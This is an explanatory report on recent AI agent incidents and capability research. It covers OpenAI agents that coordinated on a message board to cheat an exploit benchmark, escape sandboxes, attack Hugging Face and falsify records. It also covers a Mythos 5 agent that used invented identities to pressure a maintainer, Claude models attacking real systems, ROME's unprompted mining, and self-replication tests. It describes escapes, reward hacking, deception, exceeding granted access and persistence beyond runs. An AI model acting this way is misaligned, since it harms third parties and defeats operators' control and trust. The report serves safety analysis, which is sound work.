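For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt could read what the agents had written before acting. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and took no payment from the company. OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents whose transcripts they had. They estimate that the transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of activity on the board in the week of the attack.

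The investigation had several limits, some of which affect the question of planning:

- **Period.** It covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. It therefore left out the training runs in which agents first learned to misuse the package service, and most of the later attack on OpenAI.
- **Questions.** OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven. They did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
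- **Access.** OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without the report noting it. They could not run the main model themselves.
- **Readers.** A typical transcript was far too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack. It made errors, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.
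- **Falsified records.** At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that agents had inserted. All of those the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

The possible exaggeration matters most here, because a model that summarises millions of words of activity may well give a tidier account than the agents' own notes would support.

### Signs of planning

About 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times.

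The agent that started the board had worked on its task for hours and concluded that nobody could solve it in the intended way. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger token budget. The first agent gave it a write-up of its findings, which the second used to decide what it did not need to recheck. The second agent then became the board's main organiser. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments, and many recipients passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

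Most of this work served the agents' stated goal of finding a general way to make the test accept a cheat, which they had set in advance. In one project, they tried to replace a target program with an easier version. They had to build the easier version, store it where the test might fetch it, and get the test to load it. They completed the first two stages but got stuck on the third, which needed a restart that they could not trigger. This was a real multi-stage plan, since the agents chose each step to prepare for the next, and it failed at the stage they understood least. They also tried to predict when restarts would happen. At least one confident prediction was wrong, and other agents quickly rejected it.

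Another project continued after the agents that worked on it had finished. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so no agent could learn how the test had scored it. The agents therefore arranged for some of them to leave something running that would report back to the board after their runs ended. The first attempts revealed little. The organiser then gave the project to a series of other agents, which recruited volunteers that had little of their own budget left. One volunteer's report eventually revealed part of the command that started the scorer. That volunteer gained nothing from the experiment, which could have ruined its own task.

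The agent that had invented the method decided against using it. It estimated that its experiment had a more than 10% chance of spoiling its task and could help in less than 5% of cases, so it removed the experiment minutes before submitting. A multi-stage escape would need the same kind of foresight, because the model would have to weigh risks against benefits before taking irreversible steps.

An earlier episode also shows signs of foresight. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that in June, one agent noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup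 page that would come last in that order.

### Signs of search

The attack on Hugging Face looks much less planned than the projects it grew out of. It began on 9 July, when the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had login details. Another agent found some a day later. Several agents then tried to open accounts and request access, with mixed results. Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the login details discovered a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers release private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack, and the share of the board's active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

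Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. They joined in the hope of finding something useful. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
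| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| A restart of the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail, but if it is accurate, it suggests that most agents chose to join without being ordered to. The board's main organiser was not the main coordinator of the attack. It assigned agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and its own test, though it thought a connection was unlikely, and lost interest when they found none. Other agents took over coordination once the attack was under way and assigned each participant a specific area to work on.

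Much of the searching seems to have come from agents stuck on tasks they couldn't solve. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them reason. An agent with a solvable task or a small reasoning budget would usually have finished before it looked for another way.

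Discoveries accumulated over weeks, although no agent had to intend this. Some survived as notes that later agents read, and training may have preserved others. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found cases in which a model was rewarded after accessing things it was not supposed to reach. In one, an agent that had to recreate a software library copied the hidden original. This sort of probing became more common during a run that contributed to the main model in the attack. That model had also trained while the first message board existed. Rebuilding the package service deleted the notes but could not remove a habit the model had already learned, which may help explain why its agents set up a new board so quickly.

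The agents also misunderstood how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had a way to work out the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. OpenAI notes that all this work did not improve the agents' scores.

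Few planners would go to so much trouble without testing the assumption behind it. But this assumption was hard to test, because submitting an answer ended a run before the agent could see its score. The agents recognised that they hadn't tested it, and some of their most elaborate experiments were attempts to do so.

The agents were trying to pass the test, but the two reports differ on what they wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that looked for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In their sample, about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators found these motives hard to separate, because a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both a solution and details of the scoring.

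### How cooperation made the agents more capable

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Simple arithmetic shows why sharing helps so much. Suppose an escape has n stages, N agents work on it, and each agent has a chance p of passing any one stage. If a single success lets the whole group move on, the group completes every stage with probability

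(1 − (1 − p)^N)^n

If an escape had four stages and an agent had a 1% chance of completing each, one agent working alone would succeed about once in 100 million attempts. If 700 agents worked without contact, the chance that at least one completed all four stages would be about 7 in a million. If they shared every success, so that all of them could start the next stage once one had completed the last, the group's chance would be over 99%.

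The formula treats attempts as independent, as it did for repeated attempts by one agent, so it exaggerates what many identical agents could do. The July agents' attempts probably varied more than repeated runs of one task would, because the agents had different target programs and token budgets.

The formula also leaves out the considerable difficulty of working together. Agents overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to wait. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead when nobody did. Several seem to have crashed their own runs while testing methods that agents on the board wanted. The agents dealt with these problems as they came up. For example, after one agent accidentally posed as another, some began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, though at least one then acted on a signature it had not checked.

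It is hard to say how much the cooperation added, because individual agents were already very capable. OpenAI attributes the two breakouts into a virtual machine on 9 July to separate agents, but agents were trading findings all day. The board's organiser also got out of its container that day, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell whether it had worked out how to do so itself or had combined other agents' results.

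Later agents could also use what earlier ones had discovered. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access without repeating days of work. An operator who assesses one agent at a time could miss that it is building on other agents' work.

### A loss of control, or cheating on a test?

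OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that today's models make a loss of control possible. Cotra went further in a personal essay, writing that compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. Cotra argued this because the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their deception had all increased so much in a short time. Another jump of that size might lead agents to maintain a hidden presence in a company's systems, which Cotra expected frontier models to be capable of within about six months. Cotra also noted that the July agents had not tried very hard to hide from people.

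Others saw a system that cheated at the task it had been given. "It's not gone rogue," the computer security specialist Alan Woodward said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He thought it had done what its testers asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" because the behaviour was so far outside what OpenAI intended, but he did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of a security start-up, called the test normal and thought better isolation could have limited the breach, but he expected people to look back on it as a turning point. All three spoke before the August reports, when outsiders did not yet know about the message board or the number of agents.

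Those reports support Woodward on several points. Nearly all the agents that joined in the busiest hour were looking for something that might help them pass. They tampered with records to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive people. OpenAI later found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This suggests the behaviour depended heavily on the conditions of the test.

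Other findings are harder to explain if the system was doing as it was told. Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and most of these carried on. A few refused to take part. In one exchange, an agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulation. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person what was happening, but none in which it tried to.

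Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help others. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in other settings, so these agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Even so, they were no longer pursuing the task OpenAI had set.

The disagreement is partly about what "losing control" means. A company can lose control of agents that are only pursuing a good score, and for much of May, June and July OpenAI did not control what its agents did on the internet. Cotra's forecast also depends on whether similar agents would pursue larger aims over longer periods, which the investigation did not cover and the July records can't settle.

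### Shorter incidents

The 2024 case of OpenAI's o1 was much simpler, since the model needed only one exposed interface and acted alone.

AISI's July 2026 incident was not an escape, because the agents already had internet access. AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

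Most of the actions were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence that the attempt caused harm.

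This agent kept several invented people consistent and adjusted its approach when someone resisted. That is good evidence that it could plan over days, but almost no evidence about whether it could plan an escape. AISI gives the difficulty of the task as one cause of the agent's overstepping. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but it also overstepped in runs where it had everything it needed.

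Here too, agents found what other agents had left behind. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Sharing like that in July could therefore happen wherever agents had a common place to leave things, and did not depend on a feature unique to OpenAI's models.

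Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six of 141,006 runs. The evaluation company Irregular had built the exercises, and the instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations and broke in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI reports a similar case from Irregular's tests, in which one of its models attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. OpenAI says this was neither a sophisticated escape nor the use of an unknown flaw.

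In one of the Claude runs, Mythos 5 clearly worked backwards from a goal. It wanted to publish a malicious software package, which required a series of things, each dependent on the next. The last was money, which it tried and failed to get, so it backtracked and found a free route. A conventional planning program works in roughly this way, though Mythos 5 had to discover its options as it went. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it.

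Anthropic first judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything around them was simulated. It changed its mind in a later, longer assessment, which added a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped by itself during its incident, but it carried on in most reruns from the same point, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. In every incident, the agents worked alone, for about 10 to 34 hours per run.

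Another OpenAI agent escaped on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its sandboxes. The agent was working on an information-search task and should have had no internet access, but it found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a network service it could still reach. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company attributed the escape to a gap in its network restrictions and stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI later gave 1 October as the end date of the pause. According to the published description, the escape did not require a long series of stages, because the agent only had to notice one overlooked connection and work out how to use it.

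| Incident | Models | What stood in the way | What the agents used |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | o1 | A test host with an interface left open | One configuration mistake |
| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Containers, virtual machines and network controls | Several flaws, some of them new, and other agents' findings |
| Anthropic's tests, January to July 2026 | An early Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Nothing, by mistake | Basic techniques |
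| AISI, July 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing between the agents and the internet, on purpose | Deception and public services |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An unnamed model in testing | Network restrictions with a gap | One overlooked connection |

Only the second of these incidents shows agents getting through several working barriers. The open connections, like the exposed interface in 2024, let agents do harm with far less skill.

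### How capable the models were

The named models were all at or near the frontier when their incidents happened, so none of these cases directly shows what a moderately capable model could do then. Several have since fallen behind. Opus 4.6 was still unreleased when it attacked real systems in January, and by December it was well behind the best models. Mythos 5 was among the strongest models in July, but an open-weight model has since matched it on AISI's cyber ranges. The January incident suggests that a model now in the middle of the rankings could attack real systems if an operator left a connection open by mistake.

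It is harder to draw conclusions about such models from the July breakout, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the internal model's agents with the main chain of discoveries. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the methods on another Hugging Face worker and used login details from the board to copy some private data. When one of them tried to extend its access, Hugging Face's systems blocked the attempt. Because so few Sol agents were involved, their lack of major discoveries is weak evidence that the model could not have made them. Their actions do show that an agent can use a route that another has found, which takes less skill than finding it.

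OpenAI had trained the internal model, which led the attack, to persist and to work with other agents. Those traits kept its agents searching after most approaches had failed. Its size does not explain why it led, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could train the same traits into a smaller model.

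## How far have smaller and open-weight models got?

Small open-weight models can already complete several steps in a row, each depending on the last, when the target is easy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a weakly protected server and set up a working copy of a model there. A model with 27 billion parameters succeeded in a third of its attempts. The best open-weight models of 2026 were about half a year behind frontier models in cyber skills.

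Researchers have tested smaller models more directly on self-replication than on multi-stage escapes. A model replicates itself when it copies its weights and the software it needs to another computer and starts the copy there. The replication tests resemble the later part of an escape, when an agent sets itself up on a new machine. But the agent can usually reach the machines it needs from the start, so the tests provide little evidence about breaking out of a sandbox. In tests of container escape, smaller models from 2025 rarely exploited any but the easiest weaknesses.

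### The parts of self-replication

AISI's RepliBench, from 2025, divides self-replication into four problems: getting a model's weights, obtaining a computer to run them on, setting up the copy there, and keeping access to that computer. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require or buying computing power from a cloud provider.

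Air and colleagues report that on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a frontier model from February 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. That is a generous standard, since a chance of about 7% per try is enough to meet it if the tries are independent.

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives average success rates on 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 scored below 5%, while two frontier models scored above 60% by the summer of 2025. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up the copy and to keep their access afterwards.

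AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete all the parts in sequence without anyone noticing. If the parts were independent, a model with a 60% chance of completing each of the four would complete them all 13% of the time. AISI had also not seen any model try to replicate itself without being asked.

### Replication with the access supplied

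Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole self-replication process at once in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They built 32 systems on different open models, with up to 123 billion parameters, and gave each ten attempts to copy itself. An attempt succeeded if the copy ran separately from the original and answered a request.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. Two of them, including one built on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, succeeded in 70% of attempts. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, also succeeded. The paper gives the success rate at this size as 30% in one place and 10% in another, and ten attempts are too few for either figure to be precise.

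The main objection to this study is that the researchers granted much of the access in advance. Their instructions included login details for a service that supplied a suitable machine on request. The agent had to follow the login procedure, but it did not have to find a machine, pay for it or break into it. Air and colleagues therefore class the study with those that leave out the hacking. The study tests the stage of an escape after an agent has reached a new machine, when nobody is trying to remove it.

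That part was still demanding, because the researchers did not tell the agents how to replicate and left some necessary software off the list of what to install. The agents usually began with a vague plan and filled in the details as they learned about their surroundings. The agent built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 overcame about 90% of the obstacles it met. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model that never replicated, overcame them about half as often as the largest Mistral model.

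The agent software also helped. Before each action, it made the model write down what it understood, what was missing, what it had learned and a plan for the next three steps. Pan and colleagues think earlier tests by AI companies underestimated models because the tests did not draw out the models' full ability. If they are right, a model's score depends partly on how well the agent software structures its reasoning.

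Pan and colleagues also report that one system copied itself without being explicitly told to. However, they had told it to keep the system running through an upgrade, and it had read in a file that the upgrade would shut it down for good. Copying itself was one way to follow the instruction, so the case is weak evidence that the model was inclined to replicate.

### Breaking in before copying

Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade Research, removed the free access. Their agents had to take control of a server before they could put a copy on it. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task:

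| Model | Took control of the server | Produced a working copy | Share of controlled servers with a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 83% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
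| Qwen3.5-35B | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0% |

The number after each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 12 of 36 runs (33%), the same rate as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their true rates could differ, since the 95% intervals are about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4 and 22% to 47% for the Qwen model. GPT-5 produced no working copies in 47 runs, and GPT-5.1 produced none in 85.

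The researchers had the Claude and GPT models copy Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves, because the Claude and GPT weights are private. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could install another model on a server it had broken into. The comparison with the small Qwen models is also uneven, because these had less data to transfer and handed the copying to a second agent, whereas each Claude or GPT agent did the whole job in one session.

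Older Claude models took control every time but rarely got a copy working, which fits AISI's finding that the later parts were harder. Qwen3.6-27B broke in much less reliably, but once it had control, it got a copy working more than half the time.

The servers were easy targets. Each ran a web application that the researchers had built with a single, simple weakness, and none had security software. Exploiting the weakness also gave the agent access to login details for the server itself, which real applications rarely expose. The researchers told the agent which server to attack and equipped that server with the expensive processors needed to run a language model. They thought finding a suitable server on the internet would probably be the main bottleneck for a real self-replicating agent.

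A copy could also attack another machine. Copies made by Qwen3.5-122B produced a further working copy in 9% of runs against a second target and in 6% against a third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. This was only one run, so it does not show how often such a chain would succeed. If each copy had a 33% chance of making the next, three successive copies would succeed about 4% of the time.

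### Cheaper hardware

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested models on cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried.

Models with up to 30 billion parameters could perform many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, and stronger models could complete the whole replication process. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would be able to do the same by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

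These results are compatible with the success of Qwen3.6-27B at Palisade, because that model failed two times in three and so also made mistakes when combining steps. The hardware differed too. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the Anthropic tests were also simplified, with some security steps removed. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports a further objection, that the model in control ran elsewhere and so the experiments did not show self-replication. This objection matters for the forecast about small devices, but less for whether small models can link steps together, because the failures are better evidence on that question.

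### The ROME incident

In all of these tests, researchers told the models what to do. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, reports a case in which an open-source agent model called ROME acted without such instructions. The paper describes ROME as smaller than models with over 100 billion parameters and says it scored about 25% on a set of difficult command-line tasks. ROME was therefore well short of the frontier.

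A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some like attempts to probe the internal network. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept recurring. The researchers then compared the alert times with the training records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was running code. They saw in the logs that the agent had started the actions itself.

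In the most serious case, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have given that computer remote access. It also used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The task instructions had not asked for either, and neither was needed to complete the tasks.

The case is good evidence that a model behind the frontier may do harmful things outside its sandbox without being asked, but much weaker evidence of planning. The account mentions no barrier that the agent had to break before opening the connection, which suggests a way out was already open. It also gives no transcript of the agent's reasoning and no count of the episodes, so outsiders can't tell whether the connection and the mining were part of one plan, or why the agent did either. The paper describes the behaviour as a side effect of training the agent to use tools by trial and error.

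### How far open-weight models lag behind

Most recent estimates put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. On cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus Research tested models on offensive cyber tasks and found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. On general ability, Epoch AI reports a shorter lag, averaging four months between January and May 2026.

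A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model six months behind the best models can complete tasks only about 40% as long.

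The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. AISI found a similar split in 2025, when open models trailed by four months on an index of popular benchmarks and by up to eight on METR's longer tasks. It suggested that developers of open models may tune them more heavily for popular benchmarks, or that these models have more trouble with long tasks. In either case, public scores would overstate how well an open model would do in a multi-stage escape.

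A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models trail the frontier by about six months on cyber skills in late 2026, and the lag is likely longer on long tasks. This fits a result from December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, one of the strongest models in July, on AISI's cyber ranges. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that such models match the frontier within a year.

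### When the frontier becomes ordinary

With lags this short, "moderately capable" soon comes to mean something quite different. These are scores for several models on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Released | Position at release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Frontier | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Frontier | 149.9 |
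| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Frontier | 153.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | Smaller, cheaper model | 148.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open-weight model | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Frontier | 158.2 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so the order of models with similar scores means little. Still, within about five months of Opus 4.5's release, an open-weight model and a small, cheap model had roughly matched it. By December 2026, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were several generations old and counted as moderately capable by the standards of the time.

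Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were the frontier models in the first round of container results, but by December 2026 a middling model can do what they did. The scores of smaller models from 2025 are a poor guide to what small models can do in late 2026.

Models with equal scores on a general index may not be equally good at escaping. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.5 on AISI's short cyber tasks, but worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Air and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. Qwen3.6-27B produced working copies twice as often as Opus 4.5, though under somewhat easier conditions.

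### What weaker models can and cannot do

Models behind the frontier are good at adapting known methods. The Qwen models in Palisade's tests had to work out for themselves what kind of weakness a server had and how to exploit it. GLM-5.3 did a considerably harder task. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model had turned security fixes in six web browser releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. An operator who is slow to install updates therefore can't assume they are safe from an agent just because it is a few months behind the frontier.

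Persistence varies widely between models, and size alone does not explain the differences. In the container tests, GPT-OSS-120B usually gave up early, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Several of the open models that Pan and colleagues tested worked through a long series of obstacles.

Smaller and open-weight models find it harder to keep track of a long job. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested open-weight and closed models on making lasting copies of themselves, and identified retaining context as a significant obstacle. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B launched the required second agent in only half of the runs in which it took control of the server. When a second agent started but then failed, the usual cause was a slow transfer or a record too long for the model to read. Air and colleagues do not regard these problems as limits on capability, but an agent trying to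 escape would have to manage its own record. AISI reports that on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

Weaker models also seem worse at checking their work and recognising failure. DeepSeek-R1, for example, falsely reported escaping from containers. That model dates from January 2025, so newer open-weight models may do better. Opus 4.5, a stronger model, may have the same weakness. In Palisade's tests, it started the copied model in 26 runs but got it to answer in only six. The published counts do not show whether it missed the fault or noticed it but could not repair it.

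Better software around the model can make up for some of this. Palisade gave the second agent an empty record so it would not run out of room, and Pan and colleagues' software repeatedly prompted the model to identify what was still missing. Neither team trained its models for the task. Air and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis in which the security company AISLE found that small open-weight models with well-designed software could match frontier models on some offensive tasks.

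Cheaper models also let an operator make more attempts. A run of 100 million tokens on an AISI cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the prices AISI gave in July 2026. An operator could pay for about 70 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus 4.6 run, though extra runs would not help with steps that the model always gets wrong.

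## What capability thresholds have been written down?

None of the main company frameworks or frontier AI laws sets a threshold for the ability to escape from a sandbox. They cover related abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws, acting without supervision and evading oversight. They mention planning in a few places, but never make it a threshold by itself. A moderately capable model could therefore break out of a badly configured container while staying below most of the thresholds at which developers promise stronger safeguards.

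### How a threshold works

To set a capability threshold, a developer names an ability that could cause serious harm, tests for it, and commits to having certain safeguards in place once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a High threshold. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". An agent can escape during training or testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, so safeguards required only at release would come too late to prevent it.

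A threshold also needs a margin for error, because a test shows only what a model managed on that occasion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats a single round of testing as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do. OpenAI also counts a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. In December 2025, it similarly began planning as though its new models could pose a High risk.

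Anthropic's 2023 policy set a numerical safety buffer, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The company tested models at every fourfold increase and aimed for tests that would give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of dangerous capabilities. A model that passed at compute C should have stayed safe until 6C, and the next test would come at 4C. This works only if someone can predict abilities from compute. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also reports that, in its first year under the policy, it found that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer.

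### OpenAI's tiers

The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards on a separate list of research areas that have no thresholds.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* does have tiers for loss of control. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. These are the tiers that bear on an escape:

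| Tier | Loss of control | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes "complex, multi-step tasks" but not at an expert's level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks, and can reliably evade detection | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically |
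| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out an evasion of human control | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a high-level goal |

OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and expects them to change. Planning appears in a Tier 3 example, which describes a model that "avoids detection while operating detailed, multi-step plans", but neither column mentions a sandbox.

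The upper loss-of-control tiers require a model to be both skilled and stealthy. The agents that broke out in July were skilled, but they made little effort to hide from people. Such an escape fits the cyber tiers better than the loss-of-control tiers, although OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user".

### Anthropic's thresholds

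Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a third for automated research, and a fourth for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It has none for cyber ability, self-replication, escape or planning.

The misalignment threshold is the most relevant. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". For the threshold to apply, these features must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic mainly has in mind systems used inside AI companies, where they might influence the training of their successors.

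This threshold depends largely on how people use a model. A company could push a middling model over it by granting wide access, while a stronger model confined to a sandbox might stay below it. But an agent that escapes may take access that nobody granted, and a developer who applied the threshold only to the access it had granted would miss this case.

### How self-replication lost its threshold

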